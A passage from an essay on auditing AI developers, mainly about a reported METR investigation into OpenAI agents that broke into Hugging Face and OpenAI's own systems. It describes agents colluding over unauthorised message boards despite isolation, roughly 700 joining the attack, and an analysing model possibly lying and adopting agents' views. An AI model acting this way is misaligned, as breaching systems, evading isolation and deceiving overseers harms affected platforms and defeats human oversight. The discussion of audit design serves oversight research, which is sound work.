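The Act's documentation duties come closest to requiring understanding. Developers of general-purpose models must record their main design choices and the reasons for them. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the documentation must also explain the system's general logic. But a developer can describe how it built and trained a model without knowing why the model refuses one request and answers another. Many developers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, and they can usually choose the outside body when the Act requires one.

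### METR's terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's law did not require OpenAI to report this. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI nevertheless invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

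METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had agreed seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added the question of whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent another attack.

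OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR had the right to describe the general terms, and it states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

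METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also expanded METR's access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR already had some of these transcripts.

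METR then tested whether the collection was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors that rely on a developer's records could use the same check if they have a second set to compare. But OpenAI did not have to extend the investigation, and METR would have had a much weaker report to publish if the investigation had stopped after two days.

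The investigators also depended on OpenAI to analyse the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out. METR also found that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An auditor could reduce this dependence by running another company's open-weight model on the developer's premises, so the transcripts would stay there.

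Although METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the investigation, it took no fee, and so avoided the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. However, it says in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission shows that an auditor can depend on a developer for access as well as for money. Paying auditors from a central fund would leave them dependent on developers for access unless they also had a legal right to it.

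### Evaluators inside and outside the company

Some people have proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies for longer periods. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, with a few embedded evaluators who have extensive access at one end and many outside auditors who have more independence but less access at the other.

Developers have secrets to protect. Goyal and colleagues note that even people with ordinary access to a model have extracted its training data or trained an imitation of it. Embedded evaluators can examine the weights and internal records on site. They can also talk to staff, which METR found helpful for understanding how OpenAI had put its data together. But the developer then controls the evaluators' working conditions and may expect to review what they write before they publish it.

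The main danger is capture, in which evaluators gradually adopt the company's view or serve its interests. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But the auditors they studied in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each factory. Someone who works alongside a developer's staff for months would find it harder to accuse them of misleading the regulator, especially if that person hoped to work there one day.

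Outside auditors have less to lose by being critical, and a regulator can replace them more easily. But they usually get less access, which matters most when the developer may be manipulating its answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor could sometimes accept less access in return for more data or computing power. But the developer may control those too. For example, at METR's request, OpenAI raised the limit on how much text its models could process for the investigators from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

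A regulator could use both kinds of evaluator. It could appoint a small team to work inside the developer for a fixed term, pay its members from a central fund, and bar them from taking a job there for some time afterwards. A separate outside auditor could repeat some of the team's tests. Both would send their full reports to the regulator. The developer could ask to keep trade secrets out of the public version, but the regulator would decide what counted as a trade secret.
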